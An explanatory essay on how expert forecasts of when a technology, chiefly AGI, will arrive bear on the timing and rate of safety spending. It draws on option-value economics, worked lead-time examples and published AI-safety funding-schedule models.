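# How expert estimates of when a technology will arrive affect the timing of safety investment

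## What a feasibility estimate is and how it can reach a budget

Governments, firms and research funders often ask experts how far away a powerful technology is, and use the answer in deciding when and how much to spend on protection against it. They have done so for nuclear weapons, quantum computers and artificial intelligence (AI), among others. In the simplest case, an adviser tells an official that a dangerous technology is "probably thirty years away", and the official must either fund protection in this year's budget or leave the decision to a successor.

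In October 2016, the White House published a report on preparing for AI. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, reproduces the key passage. In it, the government's technology committee agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, was at least decades off. The report still recommended investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. A distant forecast therefore doesn't rule out advice to invest, although a recommendation doesn't guarantee funding.

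### Terms

A *feasibility estimate* is an expert's judgement of whether and when people can make a technology work, given as a date, a range or a probability. A *timeline* is a person's or group's probability distribution over the date a technology arrives. People call it short if most of the probability falls on early dates and long if most falls on later ones. *Safety investment* means money, staff, rules or institutions meant to reduce harm from a technology rather than to build it. The *lead time* of a safety measure is the time from the decision to adopt it to the day it works.

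"Probably thirty years away" is a feasibility estimate, but it leaves out how probable "probably" is and which event the expert has in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND whose prose was mostly drafted by language models under the researchers' direction, separates the demonstration of a capability from its deployment and its effect on society. These may happen years apart. The demonstration usually matters most for safety, because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous once it exists, even if nobody sells it.

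### Two timelines with the same median

Suppose two experts both give a median estimate of thirty years, meaning that each thinks the technology is as likely to arrive before then as after. Expert A sees a 2% chance that it arrives within ten years, and Expert B sees a 15% chance. An adviser who passes on only the median will report the same estimate for both.

They can call for opposite decisions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a protective programme has a lead time of four years and that the technology would do $50 billion of damage if it arrived with no protection in place. The official can start the programme now and have it working from year 4, or put the decision off for six years and have it working from year 10. The delay matters only if the technology arrives between those two dates. If F(t) is the probability that it arrives within t years, the delay raises the probability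 that the technology arrives without protection by F(10) − F(4).

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 30 years | 30 years |
| Arrival within 4 years, F(4) | 0.2% | 3% |
| Arrival within 10 years, F(10) | 2% | 15% |
| Risk added by delay, F(10) − F(4) | 1.8 points | 12 points |
| Expected damage from delay | $0.9 billion | $6 billion |

If waiting six years would save $2 billion, the official should wait on A's timeline and start at once on B's. The calculation does not use the median. The example assumes that the programme gives full protection once it is ready and that nobody learns anything in the meantime. If officials expect to learn, waiting also has *option value*, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

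Lead time matters as much as the early part of the distribution. If the programme took ten years, funding it today would be too late for any arrival in B's 15%, and the reason to start now would be the chance of arrival between years 10 and 16.

Real timelines are lopsided in a similar way. Toby Ord, a philosopher, discusses an example in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay of March 2026. The example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median is about four years away, but he gives a 10% chance to arrival within one year and another 10% to arrival more than 25 years from now. His odds are 28% for the current US presidential term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later terms together. Ord objects that almost anyone who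 hears "four years" will take it to mean roughly three to five. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would be preparing for an outcome that Kokotajlo gives about a one in three chance.

### From the estimate to the budget

For an estimate to protect anyone, an expert has to make it, someone has to report it to a decision maker, the decision maker has to believe it and change a budget or a rule because of it, and the resulting measure has to work before the technology arrives. Any of these steps can fail even when the others succeed. An official may believe an estimate that turns out wrong, or believe a sound one and spend nothing. So we need to ask separately whether the estimate was right, whether decision makers believed it, and whether they acted on it.

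The judgement itself may be poor. Sarma and colleagues point out that, for advanced AI, researchers know the subject but have no particular skill at forecasting, while people with a good forecasting record usually lack the subject knowledge, and that nobody has an empirical basis for weighting one group against the other.

A range tends to become a single date when an estimate is reported. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) writes that exact predictions of policy outcomes are routine and statements of uncertainty are rare, because the public and the scientific community both reward strong conclusions. In a National Academies publication, he speculates about the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress. Its analysts know that their single figures should have ranges, but they may think members of Congress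 can't deal with uncertainty, or may not want to disturb a good reputation. One of the infectious-disease modellers interviewed for *Wrong, but Useful* had a similar worry, that officials might ignore important advice if the adviser was too open about the chance of its being wrong.

Analysts may be mistaken in what they believe about their readers. Manski notes that comparable British estimates do include uncertainty, which suggests that leaving it out is largely a habit. Still, putting the range in the report may not be enough. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, showed policymakers, aid staff and researchers the results of studies of development programmes and varied the width of the confidence intervals. The participants responded too little to the width, and the researchers did no better than the policymakers. It may work better to report fewer uncertainties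 and choose them more carefully. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* recommends that scientists work out which uncertainties matter most to the decision. For the official with the thirty-year estimate, that would be the chance that the technology arrives in the years just after the lead time runs out.

A decision maker who receives the estimate intact may still distrust it. Meyer, De Franco and Otto study why governments notice and accept some warnings of violent conflict abroad but ignore or disbelieve others. They treat this as a problem of persuasion, in which the source's identity matters as well as the content. Past accuracy is one reason to trust a source. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* presents a mathematical model, prompted by the World Health Organization's pandemic alerts, in which an agency must weigh getting a proper response today against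 protecting its reputation, which affects the response to later warnings. An expert on a technology thirty years away has less opportunity than that agency to build a record of accuracy, because such forecasts can't be checked often or soon enough. Giving a single date can also damage trust if the date passes without the predicted event. Ord expects that if 2027 passes quietly, some people will dismiss everyone they associate with that year, although *AI 2027* was meant as an illustrative early scenario.

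An official who believes a forecast still has to weigh it against other considerations. Sarma and colleagues call forecasts one input among several, alongside the decision maker's values, the available options, fiscal and political limits, and tolerance for risk, so two people who accept the same forecast can reasonably act on it differently. They suggest that one reason officials have made so little use of forecasts is that knowing an event has a 20% chance tells them almost nothing about whether a given action would change that chance. Terms of office are a further obstacle. Thirty years is seven and a half US presidential terms, so the official who funds protection bears the cost now, and any credit will go to somebody else.

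The National Intelligence University (2024), a US government institution, distinguishes "exploratory" warning, which informs strategy, planning and resource allocation, from "transition" warning, which informs decisions to carry out plans or take preventive action against a specific threat. A thirty-year estimate is exploratory, so any effect it has had should appear in research programmes and planning documents. The absence of emergency measures is only weak evidence that the estimate had no effect.

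Even if officials do everything else well, they can fail at the last step if preparations take longer than the technology takes to arrive. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to be resolved before the events themselves, when only the crudest responses will remain. But starting early also has risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

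### Why cause is hard to establish

Suppose a laboratory demonstrates a working prototype. Experts cut their median estimate of the time until the technology arrives from thirty years to twelve, and within a year the legislature votes money for protection. The new estimate may have influenced the vote, but the legislators also saw the demonstration, which may have alarmed them without any help from the experts. Researchers could separate the two influences by studying cases where experts revised their estimates on evidence the public never saw, or where a spectacular demonstration left expert opinion unchanged, but such cases are uncommon.

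Direct alarm may be weaker than the example implies. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that AI systems had passed professional examinations and exhausted tests designed to last for years, yet policy had not changed dramatically in response to any single milestone. This is a broad impression that they did not measure, but it counts against the idea that officials react to each new capability as they see it.

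People may also cite an estimate to support a decision they have already made. Manski calls choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion "conflating science and advocacy", and people who quote estimates can do much the same. An agency that already wants a programme will cite the short timeline, and a firm that dislikes a proposed rule will cite the long one. A wide range of credible dates makes this easy. Ord predicts that many ministers, on hearing how uncertain the date is, will adopt the timeline they like best, and compares them to a mayor who learns that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not. In such cases the decision shapes the belief, so finding an estimate in a speech or strategy document is weak evidence that it influenced the decision. Stronger evidence would be dated papers showing that the estimate reached the decision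 maker before the decision, and that somebody considered what to do if the date were different.

Some safety investment would have gone ahead whatever the experts said. Sarma and colleagues list technical expertise in government, the capacity to test AI systems and forums for international coordination as worth having whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050. They contrast these with strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense only on a short timeline. An official who funds a testing laboratory may sincerely cite a forecast that made no difference to the decision.

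Forecasts can also change the date they predict. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may bring the technology forward, and pessimistic ones may slow it down. The standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. The semiconductor industry planned around the trend, and Gordon Moore himself came to call it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". An estimate may therefore prove accurate partly because people acted on it.

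The effects of long estimates can also be hard to detect. If an official asks for no money because they believe a technology is thirty years away, the estimate has had a large effect but has produced no programme and probably no document. Researchers who start from existing safety programmes and trace their causes will miss every such case.

No single kind of evidence avoids all these problems. Economists can derive how a decision maker ought to respond to a given timeline, lead time and cost, but they cannot learn from theory whether any official responds that way. Researchers can use the record of past forecasts to judge whether estimates were right, but not whether anyone with a budget believed them. Historians of a single case, such as the atomic bomb, can trace an estimate through letters and minutes to an appropriation, but they cannot observe what would have happened without the estimate,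 and they tend to study technologies that did arrive. Experimenters can best establish cause because they randomly assign who receives the information. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, in which mayors and other officials were willing to pay personally for the results of impact evaluations and changed their beliefs when they learned them. But an evaluation of an existing policy is very different from a forecast of a technology thirty years away, and no experimenter can wait to see whether a safety measure was ready in time. The published plans and budgets of governments and firms show which estimates they cite and what they spend, but not whether they would have spent less if the experts had given a later date.

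## When it pays to act before the date is known

The comparison of Expert A with Expert B assumed that nobody learns anything while the official waits. In practice, prototypes work or fail, and an expert whose range spans forty years today may be able to narrow it to ten in a few years. An official who expects such news has a reason to hold the money back until it arrives. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, mostly for forests, roads and polluted lakes. They found that much depends on *irreversibility*, meaning that a cost or harm cannot be undone. Both the spending on protection and the harm that follows from spending nothing may be irreversible.

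### What waiting is worth

Two papers from 1974 began this line of work. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that somebody wants to develop. Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In each case the planner doesn't yet know how much the land will be worth if left alone, may find out later, and can't restore it after building. The simplest form of cost-benefit analysis replaces every unknown quantity with its average and approves the project if expected benefits exceed expected costs. Henry proved that a planner who uses this method makes irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome.

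Suppose, for example, that developing a valley is equally likely to be worth 14 more than leaving it alone or 10 less. The average gain is 2, so a planner following the usual rule would build. But suppose the planner can wait a year, learn which case is true, and lose only 1 by building late. The planner will then build only in the good case, and the expected gain is half of 13, or 6.5, so waiting is better than building now for an expected gain of 2.

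A planner who waited a year and learned nothing would still build, for an expected gain of 1. The other 5.5 of that 6.5 comes from learning, and environmental economists call it the *quasi-option value*. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, whose 1994 book applied the mathematics of financial options to business investment, define option value as the best result when the investor can act now or later, minus the best result when the choice is now or never. Here that is 6.5 minus 2, or 4.5. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that both measures lead to the right decision, but with different rules. With Dixit and Pindyck's measure, the planner waits whenever it is positive. With the quasi-option value, the planner adds the 1 from postponement alone and waits if the total exceeds the 2 that the project would earn today.

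The same reasoning applies to firms. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, points out that with most business investments, the firm can't get its money back but can put off the decision until it knows more about prices and costs. There is some evidence that people behave as the theory recommends. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* reports that the timing and size of capacity investments at Canadian copper mines fit option theory better than the simple rule of investing whenever the expected net return is positive. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support for Henry's result in the choices of experimental subjects. But mine owners can watch the copper price and they bear the loss if they invest too soon, while an official with a thirty-year forecast gets much poorer feedback.

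Safety investment is often hard to reverse and possible to delay, the two features Pindyck describes. A government that builds a laboratory to test one kind of device, and trains staff to run it, will recover little if the device never appears. Option theory then gives a reasonable argument for delay, but only if waiting will bring new information. As the OECD's *Quasi-option value* puts it, if the ignorance "cannot be resolved then there is nothing to be gained by delay". An official who wants to wait should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn, and by when.

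### When inaction is the irreversible choice

In the cases of the forest and the valley, acting is the irreversible step. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, consider the opposite case, in which failing to act is irreversible. Their example is a polluted lake. Once enough nutrients from sewage have built up, trout may not return even after the water is clean again, because another species has taken their place. An authority that controls the pollution can let it resume if it later learns that the lake was never in danger, but one that waits may learn of the danger only after the damage has become irreversible.

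Fisher and Hanemann quantify this asymmetry by comparing what future news is worth to an authority that controls pollution today with what it is worth to one that doesn't. The prospect of learning strengthens the case for acting now if the news is worth more to the first authority, and the case for waiting if it is worth less. An official who funds protection and then hears that the technology is fifty years off has wasted money, perhaps a lot. An official who funds nothing and then hears that it is three years off can use the news only if the protection takes less than three years to build.

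They also describe a mistake that a conscientious official could easily make, which is to revise the plan whenever new information arrives but choose each time as though no more will come. An official who does this looks responsive but can still get the first decision wrong, because they ignore how much each choice limits their ability to act on later information.

Pollution control also has sunk costs. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) cites the economist Charles Kolstad's observation that a society can't instantly get rid of its pollution-control equipment if it learns that the damage is slight. In Kolstad's model, this makes precaution a poor choice. Because both pollution and investment in controls can be irreversible, deciding whether to act early requires comparing the possible lasting damage with the possible loss on unneeded equipment.

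### When expected learning should change today's choice

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, treated the problem more generally by comparing two decision makers who hold the same beliefs today but expect to learn different amounts before they choose again. Suppose each must either commit for good or stay flexible. Better information later can raise the value of staying flexible but not lower it, and it doesn't change the value of committing, because someone who has committed can't use it. So if staying flexible is the best choice for the one who expects to learn less, it is also the best choice for the one who expects to learn more.

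Epstein found the same pattern in two cases where people choose an amount. A planner who can pave farmland for highways, but can't turn highways back into farms, should pave less today the more they expect to learn. A producer who can order equipment early at a low price, or later at a higher one, should likewise order less at the start. In both cases, information affects today's choice only if it could change the later one. If the planner would pave more land after either of two possible findings, being able to tell those findings apart doesn't affect how much they should pave today.

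The pattern does not always hold for saving. Somebody who will soon learn what return their savings can earn has a reason to save more, so that they have more to invest once they know. They also have a reason to save less, because better information will make them better off later. In Epstein's model, the net effect depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly a person dislikes gambling a given share of their wealth. The prospect of information raises saving if this measure is below 1 and lowers saving if it is above 1. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that expected learning favours flexibility more widely than economists had generally recognised, but that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

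Protection resembles saving in that people give something up today for the sake of a safer future. Gollier and colleagues asked when the expectation of scientific progress justifies giving up more. They had in mind the precautionary principle, which in the Rio Declaration says that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Their model has a good that people consume in two periods and that may prove toxic. Society chooses consumption c₁ now and c₂ later to solve

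max over c₁ of u(c₁) + E[ max over c₂ of E( v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂)) | y ) ].

Here u and v measure the benefit of consumption in the two periods, x is the unknown damage per unit, δ is the share of today's consumption that is still toxic later, and y is the scientific finding that arrives between the periods. Precaution means consuming less today (a lower c₁).

Better science has two opposite effects on c₁. Society expects to be better off because it can adjust its later consumption to the findings, which is a reason to consume more now. But it will also take more risk whenever the findings are reassuring, which makes the future more variable and is a reason to consume less now. The strength of the first effect depends on absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′. The strength of the second depends on "prudence", P = −v‴/v″, which measures how much people save to guard against future risk. Gollier and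 colleagues prove that, for small risks and for risks with only two possible outcomes, better science justifies more precaution if and only if P is at least 2A.

For the utility functions economists use most, which have constant relative risk aversion γ, A equals γ/c and P equals (1 + γ)/c, so the condition holds exactly when γ is below 1. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100. In a simulation with γ at 0.5, moving from no learning to the fastest learning considered cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4. Adding the constraint that society cannot remove the toxin faster than it decays cut it to below 2. With γ at 2, learning raised consumption when there was no such constraint. With the constraint, learning raised consumption at some rates of learning and lowered it at others.

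These results give no general support to "better safe than sorry" or to "wait for the science". The condition depends on a number that economists have not been able to establish. The model also suits a hazard that builds up with use, such as a pollutant, better than one that arrives on a particular date. A protective programme that is either ready or not ready on that date is closer to Epstein's all-or-nothing choice, although here doing nothing may be the commitment. In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich add another possible reason for precaution, which is that people dislike risks whose probabilities they don't know. But Gollier and Treich (2003) argue that a competitive economy is unlikely to produce precaution even where it would be efficient.

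### Collingridge's dilemma

In most of these models, the ability to act later is either there or gone. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a gradual decline instead. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they can't foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, an engineer can alter an unused technical standard in an afternoon, but the same change may take decades once a hundred million devices rely on it.

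An official who waits should ask whether knowledge of the technology is growing faster than control over it is shrinking. Collingridge had little faith in forecasting and recommended choosing technologies and policies that would be easy to correct after a mistake. This is close to Epstein's case for flexibility, but waiting may not be enough, since keeping a technology easy to correct may require early rules or spending. The evidence dilemma in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a similar, more recent problem.

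Epstein's decision makers learn simply because time passes, and Fisher and Hanemann assume that the authority's own choice doesn't affect what it learns. These assumptions fit new technologies badly, because much of the information about a new technology comes from trying things. Engineers who attempt an early protective measure may discover how long it takes to build and which parts don't work. If nobody tries, the official may learn very little by waiting.

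### A worked example with two dates

Suppose preparation costs 10 and takes six years. If the technology arrives and nobody has prepared, the harm has a present value (its value today after discounting) of 100. The discount rate is 4% a year. The technology will arrive either in year 8, with probability p, or in year 30, and the official will learn which in year 5. Protection lasts once it is in place, and it is worth buying whichever date is correct.

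If the official waits and the early date turns out to be right, only three years remain and the preparation can't be ready. The harm of 100 follows. If the late date is right, the official can pay for preparation in year 24, and 10 paid then costs 10/1.04²⁴, or about 3.9, in today's money. The official should therefore act now if

10 < 100p + 3.9(1 − p),

which is true when p exceeds about 6%.

If the lead time is only two years, the official can wait for the news in year 5 and still start in time, in year 6 if the early date is right or in year 28 if the late one is. In today's money, that costs 7.9 or 3.3. Both are less than the 10 it costs to start now, so waiting is cheaper whatever the value of p. The same is true of any lead time up to three years, the gap between the news and the early date. Mosca's inequality, a rule for deciding when to replace encryption, is based on a similar comparison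 of durations.

The other variation returns to the lead time of six years and assumes that early preparation fails half the time because the technology takes an unforeseen form. If the technology comes early, there is no time to try again, so acting now still leaves an expected harm of 50p. If it comes late, the official must repeat the work half the time, at an expected cost of 1.95(1 − p). The threshold for acting now rises to about 17%.

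| | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting | Act now if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time 6 years | 10 | 100p + 3.9(1 − p) | p is above 6% |
| Lead time 2 years | 10 | 7.9p + 3.3(1 − p) | never |
| Lead time 6 years, early work fails half the time | 10 + 50p + 1.95(1 − p) | 100p + 3.9(1 − p) | p is above 17% |

The median date has little effect on the decision, which depends far more on the lead time, the probability of early arrival (p) and the chance that early work will prove useful. The median is year 30 for every p below 50%, so it is the same for an official who should wait because p is 5% and for one who should act because p is 40%. Moving the late date from year 30 to year 60 raises the first threshold only from about 6% to 9%. If early work has only a 10% chance of succeeding, acting now is never worthwhile, however likely the early date.

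Expert A gave a 2% chance of arrival within ten years and Expert B gave 15%. If p is 2%, the official should wait in every row of the table. If p is 15%, they should act in the first row and wait in the third. So someone who fully accepts B's timeline can still oppose early spending if they think nobody yet knows what to prepare for. To settle that disagreement, the official would need evidence on whether today's protective measures would work against several different forms of the technology, rather than more forecasts of the arrival date.

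Quasi-option value depends on whether news arrives in time to use. In the example, with a lead time of six years, news in year 5 is worthless because it comes too late to help in the early case, and in the late case the official would have waited until year 24 anyway. With a lead time of two years and p at 10%, the same news is worth about 4.1. Without it, the official would do best to prepare in year 6 regardless, at a cost of 7.9. The news lowers the expected cost to 3.8. Toby Ord expects uncertainty about advanced AI to last until the events themselves. If he is right, waiting for clarity is a poor plan unless the safety measures can be put in place very quickly.

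An official can sometimes do better than either choice in the table. Suppose p is 10% and the lead time is six years, so that acting now, at a cost of 10, beats waiting. If monitoring could bring the news forward from year 5 to year 2, the official could safely wait, and the expected cost would fall to about 4.4. Or suppose spending 2 today on designs and legal powers would cut the remaining lead time to three years, and the main programme would still cost 10. The expected cost would then be about 5.9. This is close to what Collingridge recommended, because the official pays a little now to keep the larger decision open.

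This analysis treats preparation as a single purchase, whereas in models of spending schedules, the funder chooses an amount for each year. It also assumes perfect news. A partial warning in year 5 might leave the official nearly as unsure as before, which would make waiting less valuable.

### Small probabilities of large harm

One objection to the rule in the example is that anyone who wants money for protection can apparently justify it by describing a bad enough catastrophe. If the harm is 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls from 6% to about 0.06%. If the harm is 1,000,000, the threshold is about six in a million, and few people can prove that a probability is lower than that.

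The objection is mistaken when the harm has a fixed size. If the harm is 100 and the chance of early arrival is 0.1%, the rule supports spending now only if the programme costs less than about 0.16, so a small probability justifies only a small budget. The rule runs into difficulty when the claimed harm has no limit.

Accounting for the chance that a programme fails partly limits how much spending a large possible harm can justify. Suppose the harm is 1,000,000 and the probability of early arrival is one in ten thousand. A programme that costs 10 is then worthwhile only if it has about a 10% chance of succeeding, which is a lot to claim for protection against something nobody can yet describe. But an advocate can still offset almost any chance of failure by assuming the harm is a thousand times larger.

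Protective programmes can also do damage. A published study of how a dangerous device might work could help somebody build it, and a bad early rule could block a better one later. If the potential harm is large enough, the programme's cost becomes trivial, and the decision depends on whether the programme lowers the probability of catastrophe more than it raises it. A larger catastrophe increases the programme's expected benefit and expected harm in the same proportion, so its size doesn't help an official judge which is bigger, and with a probability of six in a million, nobody is likely to know.

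Governments also face many such claims at once. If a frightening story and a probability that nobody can disprove were enough to justify funding, the budget would run out long before governments had met every claim, so they need some way to rank the claims. Gollier and Treich warn that interested parties may exploit a lack of scientific evidence, and that the precautionary principle can serve demagogy or protectionism. Legal versions of the principle do include a limit on cost. The Rio Declaration refers to "cost-effective" measures, and the French law of 1995 requires that prevention come at an acceptable cost.

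The objection is much weaker against the thresholds in the table. A 6% or 17% chance of arrival within eight years is large enough for experts to debate with evidence, and households routinely insure against less likely losses. An official who dismisses Expert B's 15% estimate as a speculative fear is treating an unlikely outcome as if it were remote.

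## Models of how fast to spend on safety

Most funders pay for safety year by year, so they have to choose how fast to spend as well as when to start. Several researchers have built models that take an AGI timeline as input and produce a spending schedule.

### A fund that buys research and influence

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money that effective altruist donors have set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on safety research and some on influence over AGI developers, and invests the rest. The funder aims to maximise the probability that AGI goes well.

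In the simplest version, which has research but no influence, the funder's capital M and stock of research R change according to

M′ = rM − x and R′ = x^η,

and the funder chooses spending x over time to maximise

∫ p(t) · 1/(1 + e^(−l(R(t) − R₀))) dt.

Here r is the growth rate of capital and p(t) is the timeline. The fraction is the chance of success if AGI arrives at time t. It follows an S-shaped curve, so extra research helps little when the funder is badly unprepared or already nearly safe, and most in between. R₀ is the amount of research that gives a 50% chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is.

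The exponent η measures diminishing returns. Cook and Corlouer guess 0.3 for research, which means that doubling a year's spending yields only 23% more new research. Spending $100 million in each of two years therefore buys about 60% more research than spending $200 million in one, which is a reason to start early and spread the money out. The fund's growth, however, is a reason to wait. They assume the fund is growing at 20% a year, with the rate falling towards 8.5%, so unspent money would roughly double in four years.

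The full model includes influence, which loses half its value every 2.8 years. Competition from other groups eventually makes it cost 50 times as much as in 2015. The table gives the best average yearly spending from 2022 to 2030, as an approximate share of the fund. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean that the chance of success would have been 25%, 10% and 4%, respectively, if AGI had arrived immediately.

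| Median date of AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that actual spending was no more than 3% a year. They compared the best schedule with spending a constant 4% a year. At medium difficulty, the best schedule raised the chance of success by 39% if the median arrival date was 2030 and by 12% if it was 2050, so spending too slowly does more harm when the timeline is short.

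Greater difficulty favors spending sooner when the timeline is short, but later when it is long. When safety is hard, the funder starts on the flat lower part of the success curve. With decades available, it can let its money grow until it has enough to reach the steep part, but with eight years it has to spend now.

These rates depend on about 40 inputs, and Cook reports spending at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more. More than half of the wealth behind the estimate of the fund's size belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt the following month. A smaller fund and slower growth both lower the best rate in the model. Cook later ran simulations that drew nearly all the inputs at random from ranges. In these simulations, the best constant rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and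 6% afterwards. The simulations used few samples, but they suggest that 35% is right only for a funder who is confident that AGI is both near and hard to make safe.

The rates in the table also assume no late warning, meaning a period just before AGI arrives when the funder knows the date and can spend its remaining money. When Cook and Corlouer added a six-month warning in which the funder could spend 10% of its money, the chance of success rose by 36%. The best rate of spending before the warning also rose, possibly because they assumed that last-minute money achieves more if the funder already has a large stock of research and influence. In the later simulations, which include a warning, Cook instead expected that removing it would raise the best rate. The funder has more reason to save in the simulations because late money is as productive as early money, whereas in the original model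 doubling last-minute research spending yields under 4% more research.

In a second model, a team can either build up its capacity, such as by hiring and training, or use it up on direct safety work. If the median forecast for AGI is 2030, the team should use up 5–10% of its capacity a year. If the median is 2040 or 2050, it should use up no more than about 3%. Cook and Corlouer warn that these rates are sensitive to the chance of AGI in the next few years, which they set close to zero. The team should therefore start by using up its capacity faster on Expert B's timeline than on Expert A's.

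### What a better timeline is worth

If the spending schedule depends on the timeline, a funder might first pay for a more accurate timeline. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated what that would be worth. In the model, the funder is unsure whether to believe a short timeline, with a median of 2027, or a medium one from the forecasting site Metaculus, with a median of 2039. After investigating, the funder changes the weight on each timeline and recalculates the schedule. Cook compared the old and new schedules, judging both by the funder's new beliefs.

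Moving from near certainty in the medium timeline to near certainty in the short one raised the chance of success by about 40% in relative terms, so a 10% chance would become 14%. The opposite correction raised it by about 20%. Changing the weights by less than ten percentage points gained the funder almost nothing, and moving between 40% and 60% confidence in the short timeline made very little difference.

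It is less clear which error does more harm. Judging by the 40% and 20% figures, wrongly believing in the medium timeline is worse, but Cook writes elsewhere in the same post that people who are wrongly confident in a short timeline have the most to gain from correction. A survey that shifts expert opinion by a few points is not enough reason to change a budget. Cook also points out that existing spending was too low even on the medium timeline, so funders had reason to spend more before settling which timeline was right, although the answer would affect how much more.

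### Money that has other uses

Dickens, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, reaches much lower rates. Here too, all donors act as one. They start with a fixed amount of capital, don't know how much research AGI safety will require, and decide once a decade how much to spend. If they have done enough research when AGI arrives, they survive and can spend what is left on other good things. If they haven't, everyone dies. For any given arrival date, the payoff is

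P(enough research) × log(remaining capital).

If the median estimate of AGI's arrival is a decade away, the donors should spend 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% a year if AGI still hasn't arrived. If the median is around 2050, the best spending rate peaks at 3% a year. If the median is 100 years away, they should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

The gap between 5% and 35% comes largely from different assumptions about what leftover money is worth after AGI arrives. In Cook and Corlouer's model it is worth nothing, so the funder has no reason to save any. Dickens made the same assumption in an earlier draft, where the best schedule was to spend a much larger share of the budget each decade, sometimes all of it. The logarithm in the later version rules out spending everything, because it falls without limit as the remaining capital approaches zero. Two funders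 with the same timeline can therefore choose different spending rates because they disagree about what money will be worth after AGI.

Dickens also assumes that donors can turn money into research instantly and on any scale. This makes waiting look safer than it is, because a donor in the model who starts late can still catch up. With a realistic lead time, donors would have to spend some of the money earlier.

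### Which work to do early

A spending rate does not specify what the money should buy. Ord (2014) argues in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that some kinds of work are worth far more when done early and others far more when done late. Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or something comparably permanent. Ord gives the example of a researcher who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer, only to find that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. She would have achieved more by waiting until she knew what was needed. Ord calls this problem nearsightedness.

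Other work gains from an early start. Finding out that a field is heading in the wrong direction is more useful before people have built careers there. Early training is useful for more years. Recruitment can compound, so an hour spent on it now might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research has to happen in sequence, and adding more people at the end can't replace the missing years. Ord is least sure about this point, because the business examples suggest a timescale of only a couple of years.

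Ord roughly guessed that specific safety research might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later, while growth and course-setting might be worth ten times as much. He assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. On a ten-year timeline, recruitment would have much less time to compound, and researchers would know more about the systems they were trying to protect against.

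Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, adds a reason to do direct work early. If AI arrives in 50 years, many people will have had time to work on safety. If it arrives in ten, only those working now can help, so each of them makes up a larger share of the total effort. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the resources r devoted to it. The value of one more unit is then proportional to 1/r. Let S be the case in which AI comes within 20 years and L the case in which it comes in the following 50. The value of extra work on S relative to L is

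[p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)],

where p is the probability of each case and n measures how well aimed today's work would be.

The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that today's work would be 1.5 times better aimed at the early case, and that the late case would receive ten times the resources. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so direct work on the early case was worth about three times as much as direct work on the late case. If today's work mainly attracts more work later, Cotton-Barratt replaces the last two ratios with the ratio of past work on the two problems, which the researchers put at 3. The product is then 0.66, so work on the late case is worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the early one.

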